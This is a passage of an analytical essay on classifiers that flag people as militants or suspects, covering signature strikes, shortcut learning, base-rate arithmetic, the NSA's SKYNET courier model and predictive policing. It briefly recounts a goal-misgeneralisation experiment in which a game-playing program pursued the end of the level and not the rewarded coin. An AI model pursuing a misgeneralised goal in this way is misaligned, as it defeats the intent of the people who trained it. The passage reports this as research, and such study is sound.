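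| Carrying a rifle, especially in a group | Combat function, or preparation for a hostile act | A lasting fighting role, or a specific attack that he is heading for | Hunters, people at festivals |
| Being male and of fighting age | None | Every element | Every civilian man of that age |
| Presence in a militant area | None, unless being there is itself a task, such as keeping watch for an ambush | A hostile act or a fighting role | Residents |

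Carrying a rifle comes closest to a legal element, since the ICRC accepts certain weapons as a sign of a combat function. But Bruun and Bo, two SIPRI researchers, point out that in some cultures a group of armed men may be hunting or celebrating. Sharing a chat group with militants is weaker evidence because many people have innocent reasons to be in touch with them. One plaintiff in *Zaidan v. Trump*, a lawsuit over an alleged American kill list, was a journalist who interviewed militants in Syria.

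Changes of phone can also lead the system to the wrong person. One of +972's sources said that Palestinians change phones "all the time" in war, because they lose them or give them to a friend or a wife. Officers also told the magazine that Lavender had flagged people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, or who used a device that had once belonged to one. In those cases the system had attached another man's traits to the person it flagged, an error that even a perfect proxy would not have prevented.

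SIPRI treats many of these errors as bias, which it defines as an unintended, systemic and unfair inclination towards or against certain people. It traces bias to inequalities in society, to developers' choices about data and algorithms, and to use in circumstances the developers did not expect. For instance, someone with a hearing or intellectual impairment may shout or fail to answer a soldier, and a program trained without data on such people could classify this as hostile.

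Deleting sensitive traits from the data may not hide them. Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, warn that a program can pick up patterns its developers are unlikely to notice. If only men work at a certain quarry, location records will reveal a worker's sex even if the data has no column for it.

An unbiased classifier would not necessarily follow the law, however. It could have the same error rate for men and women, and for every ethnic group, and still select people for their phone habits. Experts disagree about when using such a proxy becomes unlawful. SIPRI reports one view that very general profiles conflict with the duty to assess each target individually, and another that the law gives armed forces broad discretion in drawing up profiles. SIPRI itself argues that a criterion falls outside this discretion if it is unreasonable and leads to foreseeable,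 systematic errors.

### Signature strikes

Long before Lavender, the United States selected targets using proxies that people had defined in words. In a signature strike, the attacker does not know the target's identity and relies on a "signature", a pattern of behaviour or set of characteristics associated with militants. A "personality strike" targets a known individual. The law does not require an attacker to know a target's name, and soldiers in an ordinary battle seldom do.

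The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller wrote in *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes*, on Opinio Juris, that the vast majority of American drone attacks were signature strikes. He cited a 2010 Reuters report that only 8 per cent of the 500 "militants" killed by drones since 2008 were leaders or organisers, people whose identities the attackers could have known.

The Obama administration did not publish its signatures, the behaviours it used to target unidentified people. ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* collected descriptions that officials, most of them anonymous, gave between 2008 and 2013. The signatures they described for Pakistan included people assembling a car bomb, convoys that looked like those of leaders on the run, large groups of armed men, and "consorting with known militants". Cameron Munter, a former ambassador to Pakistan,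 said the definition was "a male between the ages of 20 and 40". One senior official recalled a joke that the CIA took "three guys doing jumping jacks" for a terrorist training camp. The rules for Yemen were reportedly stricter and often required a plot against Americans.

Some officials openly defended judging people by their company and location. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes* quotes a New York Times report in which they reasoned that people in an area of known terrorist activity, or with a senior al-Qaeda operative, were "probably up to no good". According to the same report, the administration counted military-age men killed in strike zones as combatants. In *Signature Strikes* (Opinio Juris, 2012), Heller compared this practice with the words of William Calley, the American officer whose orders led to the My Lai massacre in Vietnam.

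In *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'*, Heller (2013) counted at least 14 known signatures and tested them against the law. He asked whether each signature, if true of a person, would make that person targetable, and whether the attacker had enough evidence that it was true. A strike is lawful only if both answers are yes.

| Verdict | Signatures |
|---|---|
| Adequate | Planning attacks; transporting weapons; handling explosives; al-Qaeda compounds; al-Qaeda training camps |
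| Depends on the interpretation or on further facts | Operating a training camp; training to join al-Qaeda; armed men travelling towards the fighting; facilitating terrorism; rest areas |
| Never adequate | Military-age men in an area of terrorist activity; consorting with known militants; armed men in trucks in an area that al-Qaeda controls; a "suspicious" compound in such an area |

The adequate signatures describe hostile acts or military objects, but these have limits. In a lecture summarised by UCLA International Institute (2013), Heller said that being armed does not by itself make a man a lawful target, since nearly all men in Yemen are armed. He also said that a compound with mainly civilian uses is a lawful target only while it is in military use.

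Heller reasoned that an attacker may destroy weapons in transit and treat the deaths of the people moving them as permissible collateral damage. But like the ICRC's truck driver, these people are not targets themselves, so a classifier that listed someone as a militant for hauling ammunition far from the front would be wrong about that person's status.

Each signature in the middle row covers people with different legal positions. Armed men travelling to the fighting may be targeted before they arrive if the attacker has evidence of a specific hostile purpose. A rest area may be a barracks or a family house that occasionally lodges fighters. Of the activities that count as "facilitating", Heller considered guiding an armed group or bringing it ammunition during a battle sufficient for targeting, but not recruitment, propaganda, financing or providing food. For a trainee outside a camp, he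 wanted evidence, such as earlier participation in hostilities, that the man was more than a reservist.

The signatures Heller rejected are compatible with ordinary civilian life. Consorting with militants may suggest sympathy or even collaboration, but neither makes anyone a lawful target. According to UCLA's summary, these signatures failed on evidentiary grounds, but in the article they fail on legal grounds, because even perfect proof that a man spends time with militants would not make him targetable. The chat-group feature that added 2.0 to the invented driver's total is an electronic version of consorting with militants.

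Heller doubted that the United States usually had enough evidence for signature strikes. They mostly hit low- and middle-level militants, who are seldom investigated individually at length. The most controversial strikes also took place in areas such as Pakistan's tribal districts, where he thought intercepted calls and informants were unlikely to be available. Officials told reporters that they relied on days of drone surveillance and other sources, and one said in 2010 that the targets' "actions over time" made the threat obvious. John Brennan, then President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said in 2012 that targeted strikes complied with the principle of distinction. The government kept the evidence classified, so outsiders cannot determine whether it was sufficient. Heller also had only short press descriptions of the rules, which may have contained further conditions.

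### Why training settles on proxies

Heller could reject "consorting" because it was a written criterion. A classifier's developers choose the data and the features, but training determines how the classifier combines the features, and many combinations may fit the same data.

Suppose a training file lists 1,000 fighters and 1,000 civilians and records whether surveillance has seen each person carrying weapons to the front and whether he uses a prepaid SIM card. Every fighter has both traits and no civilian has either. A program could separate the groups by the weapons, by the card, by requiring both signs or by accepting either one. All four rules classify everyone in the file correctly, but the second and fourth would also label a migrant worker a fighter if he had a prepaid card and had never been seen carrying weapons. If logistic regression starts with equal weights for the two features,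 the weights stay equal throughout training, because the features have the same value in every example. The migrant worker then gets the same score as a man who carries weapons to the front and has an ordinary phone contract.

Real records are less complete, which can make the proxy more accurate than the legal criterion. Suppose surveillance has caught only 300 of the file's 1,000 fighters carrying weapons and none of its 1,000 civilians, while phone records show prepaid cards for 900 fighters and 50 civilians. A rule based only on weapons classifies 65 per cent of the file correctly, and one based only on cards classifies 92.5 per cent correctly. If fighters without cards are as likely as the others to have been seen with weapons, a rule that accepts either sign reaches 94 per cent. Evidence of the hostile act, which is what matters in law, adds only 1.5 points to the accuracy of the card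 rule.

Researchers call this kind of substitution shortcut learning. The term became common with a 2020 article by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, and *UNMASK* (2026) applies it to text classifiers. A standard example is a program that identifies the subject of a photograph from its background. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) notes that models can also use gender or race as shortcuts, and that average accuracy may remain high while accuracy for some groups is unacceptably low.

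A model can favour a shortcut over the correct rule even when the correct rule fits the data better. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved this for a small two-layer neural network in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Every example has d features, each equal to +1 or −1. The correct label is −x₁x₂, which is +1 when the first two features differ and −1 when they match. Neither feature alone helps predict the label. The shortcut is a third feature, x₃, which plays no part in the rule but agrees with the label in a share 1 − λ of the examples.

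The network learned the shortcut first and exponentially fast. Once the shortcut gave correct answers with a large margin on most examples, those examples barely changed the weights further, and the network made hardly any progress on the correct rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that, as d grows, accuracy approaches 100 per cent where the shortcut works and zero where it fails. This happens even with roughly enough data for the network to learn the correct rule if the shortcut were absent.

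The theorem requires exceptions to become very rare, with λ shrinking faster than 1/log d. LaBonte and Muthukumar found preliminary evidence that when the share of exceptions stays constant, the network eventually learns the correct rule but also keeps the shortcut. Like the exclusive-or rule in the theorem, direct participation depends on a combination of factors, in this case harm, causation and purpose, and a single trait that nearly always accompanies the label is easier to learn. However, direct participation is not itself an exclusive-or rule, and operational systems are not two-layer networks fed with random signs.

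Developers may not be able to remove the shortcut afterwards. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Konstantinov, 2025) found that shortcuts in vision models are spread through the whole network. The early layers mostly encoded the misleading feature, while the later layers mostly lost the relevant one.

Training on the same data can also produce different rules from one attempt to the next. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues later studied a closely related problem they called underspecification, in which data and accuracy tests may not determine which of several rules a model will use. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) examined how much of this variation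 comes from chance. They trained pools of 100 networks for each configuration, varying only the random starting weights, the order of the data, or which parts of the network were randomly switched off during training. In a further set, they varied all three.

Apicella and colleagues found that models with similar accuracy sometimes gave different answers for the same case. Even when the models agreed, the methods used to estimate each feature's importance often attributed their answers to different features. On data in tables, the form closest to a file of phone records, changing the starting weights generally produced the least overlap among the most important features. The tables included data on spoken letters and handwritten digits, so the experiment does not show how often this would happen with profiles of people. It does show that a model's high accuracy may not be enough to determine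 why it flags someone.

Two equally accurate models could therefore classify the driver differently only because their random starting weights differed. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites the phrase "crisis of justifiability" for such conflicts, as when an applicant refused a loan objects that an equally good model would have approved it. An army could train several models and flag only people whom every model classifies as a threat. This would remove some arbitrary flags, but it would not help if all the models had learned to rely on prepaid cards.

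Correct labels do not guarantee that a system learns the intended rule either. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts an experiment in which researchers trained a program to collect a coin in a video game and rewarded it only when it did so. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the program ignored the coin and went to the end of the level anyway. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation, and it arose even though the reward was correct.

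A target classifier's training data can have a gap similar to that of a program trained to pursue a goal in a game. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains that the wrong goal can do almost as well as the right one when situations that separate them are rare in training. Seeking out such situations and training on more of them gave promising results in game-like environments. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested programs from over 100 training procedures in more than 250 unfamiliar environments each, to find out whether researchers can predict from a program's training what it will do elsewhere.

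To separate fighter status from phone habits, an army would need reliably labelled examples of fighters with ordinary habits and of civilians whose habits resemble those of fighters. Positive-unlabelled learning provides no labelled civilians.

### When people do the inferring

Defenders of these tools can fairly reply that human analysts also infer status from circumstantial signs, since fighters without uniforms seldom declare their role. SIPRI acknowledges that the use of proxies in targeting is older than AI. People can also choose bad proxies without software, as they did with the four signatures that Heller rejected. B., the senior officer who used Lavender, told +972 Magazine that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. A program at least applies the same weights to everyone, which an exhausted or grieving analyst may not do.

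With hundreds of features, weak signs can add up to a high score. If the earlier logistic regression had a starting value of −5 and 200 features that each added 0.032 to a man's sum, the features would together contribute 6.4. His total would be 1.4, which gives a score just above the threshold of 0.8. He would be on the list even though no single trait counts for much and none describes a hostile act. Under the ICRC's tests, each requirement for direct participation has to be met, so evidence about a man's contacts, however extensive, cannot make up for the absence of any harmful act.

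An analyst who adds up clues can make the same mistake, but she can also notice when the clues have a common explanation. Suppose shelling drives a man from his home. He moves twice, loses his phone, buys a prepaid card and stays with a cousin in a district full of fighters. An analyst who knows about the shelling can attribute all of this to it, whereas the classifier adds a contribution for each trait. Training adjusts the weights for traits that tend to occur together, but only based on how they occur together in the training file. If the file contains few displaced people, the weights will mostly reflect what the combination meant among suspects.

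A supervisor can also ask the analyst what connects the clues to an attack, as the judges did with McFadden's account of the men at the shop window. Her explanation may be wrong or invented after the fact, but it is a claim about the man being assessed that someone can check. A list of 200 small contributions to a model's score shows how he reached the threshold, but it doesn't include a claim about what he did.

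Developers could prevent weak signs from substituting for conduct by requiring a recorded hostile act, or direct evidence of a fighting role, before the system flags anyone. The other features would then only help to rank people against whom such evidence already exists. But a tool with that requirement could not identify the unknown junior fighters the army reportedly wanted Lavender to find, because nobody had yet seen them do anything.

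## How many of the people flagged can fit the definition?

To find unidentified fighters, an army has to run a classifier over a whole population, most of whom do not fight. Even if the classifier flags most of the fighters and only a small share of everyone else, it can flag more non-fighters than fighters. The share of flagged people who fit the definition depends on three numbers. The base rate, π, is the share of the population that fits the definition. The hit rate, t, is the share of those people whom the classifier flags. The false alarm rate, f, is the share of everyone else whom it flags.

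Precision, the share of flagged people who truly belong to the category, follows from counting. A population of N people contains πN members, of whom the classifier flags πtN. It also contains (1 − π)N other people, of whom the classifier flags (1 − π)fN. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags removes N:

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

An invented territory has a million adults, of whom 3 per cent, or 30,000, are fighters. A classifier with t = 80% and f = 1% flags 24,000 fighters and 9,700 of the 970,000 other adults. The man who drives for the ministry of public works would be among the 9,700. The classifier's precision is 24,000 / 33,700, or 71 per cent. About 29 flags in a hundred are therefore wrong, even though the false alarm rate is 1 per cent, because that rate is a share of the adults who are not fighters rather than a share of the flags.

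The same classifier does much worse where members are rarer:

| Base rate | Members flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| 3% | 24,000 | 9,700 | 71% |
| 0.3% | 2,400 | 9,970 | 19% |
| 0.01% | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |

Developers can easily miss this because their test data seldom has the same mix of people as the territory. If half of the people in the test file are fighters, this classifier's precision is almost 99 per cent. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) works out how precision changes with the ratio of members to others, and *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) shows how to recompute it for any base rate once t and f are known. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) recommends plotting the result for the share of members expected in the target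 population. An agency searching for unknown fighters has to guess that share. It also has to assume that t and f will be the same in the field as in the test, which is true only if the people in the test file resemble those in the territory.

### What a lower threshold adds

Suppose that commanders want more targets and the agency lowers the threshold until the hit rate, t, rises to 90 per cent and the false alarm rate, f, to 3 per cent. The classifier now flags 27,000 fighters and 29,100 others, so its precision drops to 48 per cent. Of the 22,400 people added, only 3,000, or 13 per cent, are fighters. Lowering a threshold usually adds a smaller proportion of fighters, because the people most like the training examples are already on the list. Nobody has published Lavender's hit rate or false alarm rate at any threshold, and the 90 per cent that intelligence staff reportedly found was its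 precision at a single setting.

To reach a precision of 90 per cent while still catching 24,000 fighters, the classifier could flag only about 2,670 other people. That requires a false alarm rate of about 0.27 per cent, roughly a quarter of the original. Raising the threshold alone would not achieve this, because a stricter cut-off also misses more fighters. If it halved the hit rate to 40 per cent, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.14 per cent to reach the same precision. An agency that wants to catch many fighters with few mistakes needs features that better distinguish fighters from other people.

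When a system collects more records about everyone, an innocent person can still match fifteen suspicious traits by chance, as Pollanen (2025) explains in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*. Suppose a system checks 1,000 traits, and an innocent person has a 0.5 per cent chance of matching each one. The chance of matching fifteen traits chosen in advance is about 3 in 10³⁵. But if the system flags anyone who matches any fifteen of the thousand, the chance is much higher. An innocent person matches five traits on average and has a 0.0226 per cent chance of matching at least fifteen. In a city of a million innocent people, the system would flag about 226.

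The result depends heavily on how often a person matches by chance. If someone's work or address doubles the expected number of matches from five to ten, as it might for a taxi driver who crosses the front line every day, the same formula gives an 8.3 per cent chance of a flag, about 370 times as high. The false alarm rate is an average, so it can be low overall but high among drivers, aid workers and reporters. Pollanen models a simple count of independent matches, whereas a trained classifier gives useful traits more weight and so may do better. His model also contains no guilty people, so it cannot show how many such a system would catch.

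### SKYNET

Real hit rates and false alarm rates for military classifiers are almost always secret. An exception is SKYNET, a programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The Intercept (2015) published a presentation about it that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked. The presentation, NSA's *SKYNET* (5 June 2012), describes an attempt to find couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leadership from mobile phone metadata. This metadata shows who called whom, when and from where, but not what they said.

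The analysts began with "a handful" of phones that they believed couriers used, and looked for other phones used in similar ways. They measured 80 features covering each phone's daily routine, contacts and travel. Couriers' phones, for example, connected to more cell towers than typical Pakistani phones did. The analysts wanted to scan about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. They did not use call chaining, which follows calls outward from known suspects, so a phone could score highly without having contacted a suspect's phone.

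For the main experiment they had seven courier identities, each a phone number paired with the identity of a SIM card. They held out each pair in turn, trained the program on the other six and checked how highly it scored the one held out. For comparison they took 100,000 random Pakistani phones and assumed that none belonged to a courier. Couriers are so rare that this assumption can have had little effect on the results.

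The first method averaged the profiles of the known couriers and measured how close every other phone was to that average. Initial tests gave an equal error rate of 10 to 20 per cent, meaning that at one threshold the program missed that share of couriers and wrongly flagged the same share of other phones. It performed much worse on the same couriers when the comparison group was changed to phones seen in Pakistan and not outside the region, excluding those of the United States and its closest intelligence allies.

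The analysts then tried a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each learn a series of yes-or-no questions from a random part of the data and then vote. It did far better, if the analysts accepted missing half the couriers. They also added more training examples, which reduced the false alarm rate further. The results table, which is clearest in the copy of the NSA slides that the American Civil Liberties Union hosts, includes these figures:

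| Method | False alarm rate at a 50% miss rate | Phones already under surveillance in the top 500 | In the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Closeness to the average courier | 20% or 43%, depending on the features | | |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 5 | 1 |
| Random forest, known couriers and added examples | 0.008% | 21 | 6 |

Across 55 million phones, a false alarm rate of 0.18 per cent means about 99,000 false alarms, and 0.008 per cent means about 4,400. *Forecasting in Light of Big Data* (Hosni and Vulpiani, 2017) notes that the lower rate would be exceptionally good for a spam filter, and describes the higher figure as up to 99,000 Pakistanis whom the NSA may have wrongly labelled as terrorists. That description slightly overstates the evidence, because the slides count phones and one person may have several. The figure also assumes that the agency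 flagged every phone above the threshold that catches half the couriers, and the slides do not show that it did.

Precision depends on how many couriers' phones there were in Pakistan, a number nobody has published. If there were 1,000, the better version would have flagged 500 of them and 4,400 other phones, for a precision of 10 per cent. If there were 100, precision would have been about 1 per cent. Precision would reach 50 per cent only with 8,800 couriers' phones, or 198,000 at the earlier false alarm rate.

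These estimates rest on very few cases. The 0.008 per cent is eight phones out of 100,000, and sampling chance alone could put the true total across 55 million anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700. The hit rate is even less certain. Half of seven is three or four phones, and if the program found four, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all couriers it would find runs from 18 to 90 per cent. That range assumes the seven were a random sample, but they were the couriers the agency had managed to find, and several of the phones might have belonged to the same person.

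The analysts also reported the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the place of a hidden courier's phone in the ranking, averaged over all the hidden couriers. The added examples made this average slightly worse, lowering it from 1/9.9 to 1/14. If the analysts tested on the same seven couriers both times, at least one courier must have dropped down the list while the false alarm rate improved.

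### Patrick Ball's criticism

In 2016 the technology site Ars Technica suggested that SKYNET might be killing thousands of innocent people. It relied heavily on Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* quotes his two main objections, that the NSA had very few known terrorists with which to train and test a model, and that its assessment was worthless if it used the same records for both. Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet* reports that he called a test without records kept out of training "ridiculously optimistic".

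His first objection is clearly right. His second depends on whether the analysts tested the random forest on phones it had not been trained on. The slides show that they held out each courier in turn, but nobody outside the agency can tell whether they also held out the 100,000 ordinary phones. If the model was trained on those phones as examples of non-couriers, it could have classified them correctly because it had fitted their peculiarities. The false alarm rate on 55 million unfamiliar phones would then be higher than 0.008 per cent, possibly much higher.

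Martin Robbins replied to Ars Technica in the Guardian. According to Gerwitz's *Bureaucratic Agency* (2016), he argued that this is a normal way to sift a large dataset, that the phones at the top were leads and unlikely to be targets, and that the slides described an experiment not yet in operation. These claims matter for judging how much harm a bad test could have done, but they don't answer Ball's point about the test itself.

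### Checking suspicion against suspicion

The improvement from 0.18 to 0.008 per cent came from training the program on additional phones, which the analysts used as further examples of couriers. To find these phones, they searched intelligence reports from one NSA office for the keyword "courier" and extracted the phone numbers. They kept only the mobile numbers whose travel patterns looked "interesting" in a tool for tracking movements.

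A phone number could appear in such a report because its owner was a courier, because he had telephoned one, or because an analyst had wondered about him. The travel filter could not separate these groups, and it kept only people who travelled in ways analysts already found suspicious. Suppose the reports contained 200 numbers, 60 of them couriers', and that 30 couriers and 70 other people travelled "interestingly". The filter would keep 100 examples, only 30 of them couriers, and remove the 30 couriers whose travel was ordinary. The program would then learn mainly what "interesting" travel looks like.

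The slides do not make clear whether the analysts still tested only on the original seven couriers or added some of the new phones to the test. If they used only the seven, the lower false alarm rate was a real improvement at finding phones like those seven. If they added new phones, they were partly measuring whether a program trained on travel patterns could recover phones that people had selected for their travel patterns.

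When the analysts ran the program over all 55 million phones, they had no list of true couriers to check the results against. Instead, they counted how many of the highest-ranked phones were already "tasked", meaning under NSA surveillance. They found 21 in the top 500, compared with the 0.64 expected by chance, and wrote that this led them to believe they were "on the right track".

The result was about 33 times better than chance, so the ranking was far from random, but this is much weaker evidence that it found couriers. The chance figure implies that about one phone in 780 was already tasked. If that share refers to the 55 million, the NSA was watching some 70,000 phones. Al-Qaeda's leaders cannot have needed anything like that many couriers, so most of the tasked phones must have belonged to people under surveillance for other reasons. According to The Intercept, the visible part of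 the list of top hits included people supposedly affiliated with al-Qaeda and the Taliban, but also members of Pakistan's intelligence service and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist", all of whom counted as successes.

The agency may also have put many phones under surveillance because of the same habits that the program scored. A second presentation, The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), lists questions that analysts put to the data, such as who had travelled from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, and who often changed handsets or switched off their phones. A program that learned those habits would find phones that analysts had already picked out because of the same habits, whether or not the analysts were right. The program did not use call chaining, so it could not find these phones simply by following calls from one phone under surveillance to another, but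 it could still find them through the travel and phone habits that analysts had looked for.

The analysts had no evidence that the other 479 phones in the top 500 were flagged correctly or incorrectly. They listed the "many untasked selectors with interesting travel patterns" among their discoveries.

### The bureau chief

One slide shows the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. The analysts thought it belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's longtime bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide lists him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and notes that he works for Al Jazeera. Hosni and Vulpiani write that SKYNET gave him the highest probability of all, but the slide ranks his phone first only among those on that route.

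Zaidan told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either organisation. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden more than once and received several of his taped messages for broadcast. Files from bin Laden's house in Abbottabad suggest that al-Qaeda saw him as a journalist it was comfortable dealing with. In 2010 bin Laden discussed a documentary Zaidan was planning and told his deputies not to let him interview the family. Bin Laden also worried that governments might be monitoring Zaidan to find the people he met. The NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence declined to explain why Zaidan was on a watch list, and the NSA would not answer questions about SKYNET.

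Zaidan's phone probably did move like a courier's, as the program found. A reporter who meets militants travels where they are, and may have good reason to be careful with his phone. The Committee to Protect Journalists (2015) objected that the agency was treating legitimate newsgathering as evidence of terrorism. Hosni and Vulpiani attribute the difficulty to the word "linked". Zaidan was certainly linked to al-Qaeda in that he knew its leaders, but knowing them is different from working towards its goals, and they doubt that a classifier could infer the difference from phone records.

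The accusation against Zaidan probably did not originate with SKYNET, because the slide shows that he already had a number in the government's main database of suspected terrorists. The presentation contains no evidence for that entry. Analysts may have first suspected him because of his contacts, and the program may then have flagged him for the travel those contacts required. If so, two signs with the same innocent cause would have looked like independent confirmation. In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), Zaidan pointed out that he published his interviews and lived openly in Islamabad, where anyone with an objection could come and ask him.

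### Is a courier a lawful target?

Even a list with no false alarms would contain only couriers, and "courier" is not a category in the law of targeting. Under the ICRC's tests, whether a courier may be attacked depends on what he carries and why. A courier who takes the order for a particular attack to the people who will carry it out is part of a coordinated operation and loses his protection for the journey. If carrying such orders is his regular job, he may have a continuous combat function. Someone who carries letters to a commander's wife, money or recorded speeches is much closer to a financier or propagandist, who is normally a civilian under those tests. All of these couriers might make the same trip to Lahore and switch off their phones on the way.

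Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* warns that relying heavily on metadata could in practice replace the test of direct participation with one of membership or social association.

Only some couriers would be lawful targets, so the share of flagged people who could fit the legal definition is even lower than the precision. In the invented case with 1,000 couriers' phones, the program flagged 500 of them and 4,400 others. If each phone belongs to a different person and a quarter of the couriers carry orders for attacks, 125 of the 4,900 flagged people, or 2.6 per cent, might be lawful targets at some time. Those who carry such orders only occasionally would be lawful targets only on those occasions.

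The NSA may have had a good reason to look for couriers other than to attack them. The Intercept notes that the CIA used phone calling patterns to track a courier and find bin Laden's hiding place. That courier was valuable because he was alive and could lead the CIA to someone else.

### Leads for analysts

Low precision can be acceptable for this purpose. If 100 of 55 million phones belong to couriers, an analyst who picks phones at random will find one in every 550,000. On SKYNET's list of flagged phones, at the lower false alarm rate, the share is about one in 90, which makes the search some 6,000 times more efficient. If people investigate the flags before acting on them, the formula does not support the claim in *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy* (Schneier, 2006) that the rarity of terrorists makes it "logically impossible" for mass surveillance to be an effective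 way to find them. For each courier they find, investigators still have to watch 89 people who have done nothing, and *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) treats false positives in air passenger screening as a threat to rights in themselves.

The documents give some support to the view that SKYNET produced leads. The analysts called their results "preliminary" and wrote that much remained to be done. They said only that the number of tasked phones at the top was "hopefully" a sign that the detector worked in practice. The second SKYNET presentation lists courier models as one input among many, including travel companions, common contacts and visits to airports. A "human in the loop" then evaluates the travel reports and sets priorities. The Intercept's *GHOSTMACHINE* (2014), an NSA presentation from the same month as the courier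 slides, bears one of the same office codes. It describes lists of between 50 and more than 10,000 potential leads, which analysts were to prioritise and then examine individually. In an illustrative breakdown, only 5 per cent of the leads are of "definite interest".

None of this shows how the agency later used SKYNET's scores. Ars Technica opened its article with a 2014 remark by Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, that "we kill people based on metadata", but he did not say that the metadata came from this program or that it was the only evidence. According to Just Security, SKYNET probably did not select targets alone, and such analysis was more likely one of several sources for the people who did, though outsiders cannot know how much weight those people gave it. The Reasoner's *Probabilistic mistakes kill (possibly many innocents)* (2016) accuses the NSA of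 the base-rate fallacy, but it also mentions readers who could not believe that nobody there had noticed so large a mistake, and concedes that the slides may be very incomplete.

Zaidan and Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who had survived five air attacks in Syria, sued the US government, believing it had put them on a kill list. In 2018 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the government's argument that Zaidan could not rely on a purportedly classified document, but agreed that he had not shown a link between SKYNET and a kill list. The court assumed that he was a journalist and that his name was on a SKYNET list of potential terrorists, but found the step from there to a kill list "mere speculation", since he had not alleged that the United States had attacked anyone on the SKYNET list. It therefore held that he had no standing to sue, but let part of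 Kareem's case go ahead. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* (2018) explains that Kareem's account of the attacks was specific enough to make his belief plausible, whereas Zaidan had only his entry in an intelligence database.

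## How does the problem appear when police and border agencies look for suspects?

Intelligence agencies rarely have to defend a score in court, but an American police officer may have to justify a stop to a judge. The officer needs reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts that point to the particular person, such as the dozen trips past a shop window in *Terry*. But the scores that police departments use usually estimate how likely a person is to be involved in crime in the future.

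Suppose the driver lives in Chicago, and a well-tested model gives him a one-in-three chance of being involved in a shooting within the next 18 months. If the risk is spread evenly, that is about one in 1,600 a day, and "involved" may mean that someone shoots him. An officer who passes him in the street and looks up his score learns that he belongs to a high-risk group, but nothing about what he is doing. If he then paces past a jeweller's window and confers with two other men, the officer has facts that suggest a particular offence, although the driver's score has not changed.

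For some offences the gap is smaller. A man who expects someone to shoot him may carry an illegal gun every day, so the chance that he has one now could be far higher than one in 1,600. But the officer would still be judging the man by his group, and American courts have generally found such statistics too impersonal to justify a stop.

### Can a score count towards reasonable suspicion?

In *Big Data and Predictive Reasonable Suspicion* (2015), the legal scholar Andrew Ferguson describes reasonable suspicion as a doctrine built on "small data". In most of the cases that shaped it, an officer saw a stranger do something odd and knew little else about him. An officer who can search networked databases may know a great deal about the stranger before he does anything odd. Ferguson expects police to pick out suspects from accumulated data without observing any crime. In his view, this makes reasonable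 suspicion a way to justify stops instead of a protection against unjustified ones.

The driver's case illustrates his worry. The law requires specific facts, and a database can supply many, such as an old arrest, a cousin in a gang or an address on a bad street. These facts are specific to the driver but don't point to a specific offence. An officer who has seen only something trivial, such as the driver crossing the road to avoid a patrol car, could still use the file to meet the legal standard. People with long files would then have less protection than people with short ones for the same conduct.

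In *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment* (2016), Michael Rich asks which part of an officer's job is taken over by programs that learn from government data to identify people who are probably engaged in crime. Legal suspicion requires someone first to establish what happened, then to decide whether those facts justify inferring a crime. A camera or a phone record helps with the first step. Rich's "automated suspicion algorithms" perform part of the second, which only people had done before.

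Rich argues that if a score alone cannot establish individualised suspicion, a court has to weigh it with everything else the officer knew, as part of the totality of the circumstances. This makes sense because a program can use only the facts in its data. It may have learned that people who make several short visits to a certain building usually buy drugs there. An officer who sees one of these visitors carrying parcels to the door has a better explanation for the visits, and has to take it into account.

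So on Rich's view a score can contribute to suspicion, but it is hard to decide how much. A judge would need to know how often people with that score are committing the suspected offence, and which facts went into the score. Otherwise the officer might count the same evidence twice, by citing both a high score and a weapons arrest that had already raised it.

Simmons (2016), in *Quantifying Criminal Procedure*, argues that predictive algorithms could assess reasonable suspicion and probable cause far more accurately than officers do, so that police would stop and search fewer innocent people. But he wants developers to keep race and other improper factors out of the algorithms and their data before police use them. His argument is strongest when the alternative is a biased officer's hunch. It also depends on training the program to predict whether a person is committing a crime at the time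 of the stop, and police departments have little data on this because they find out only about the people they stop.

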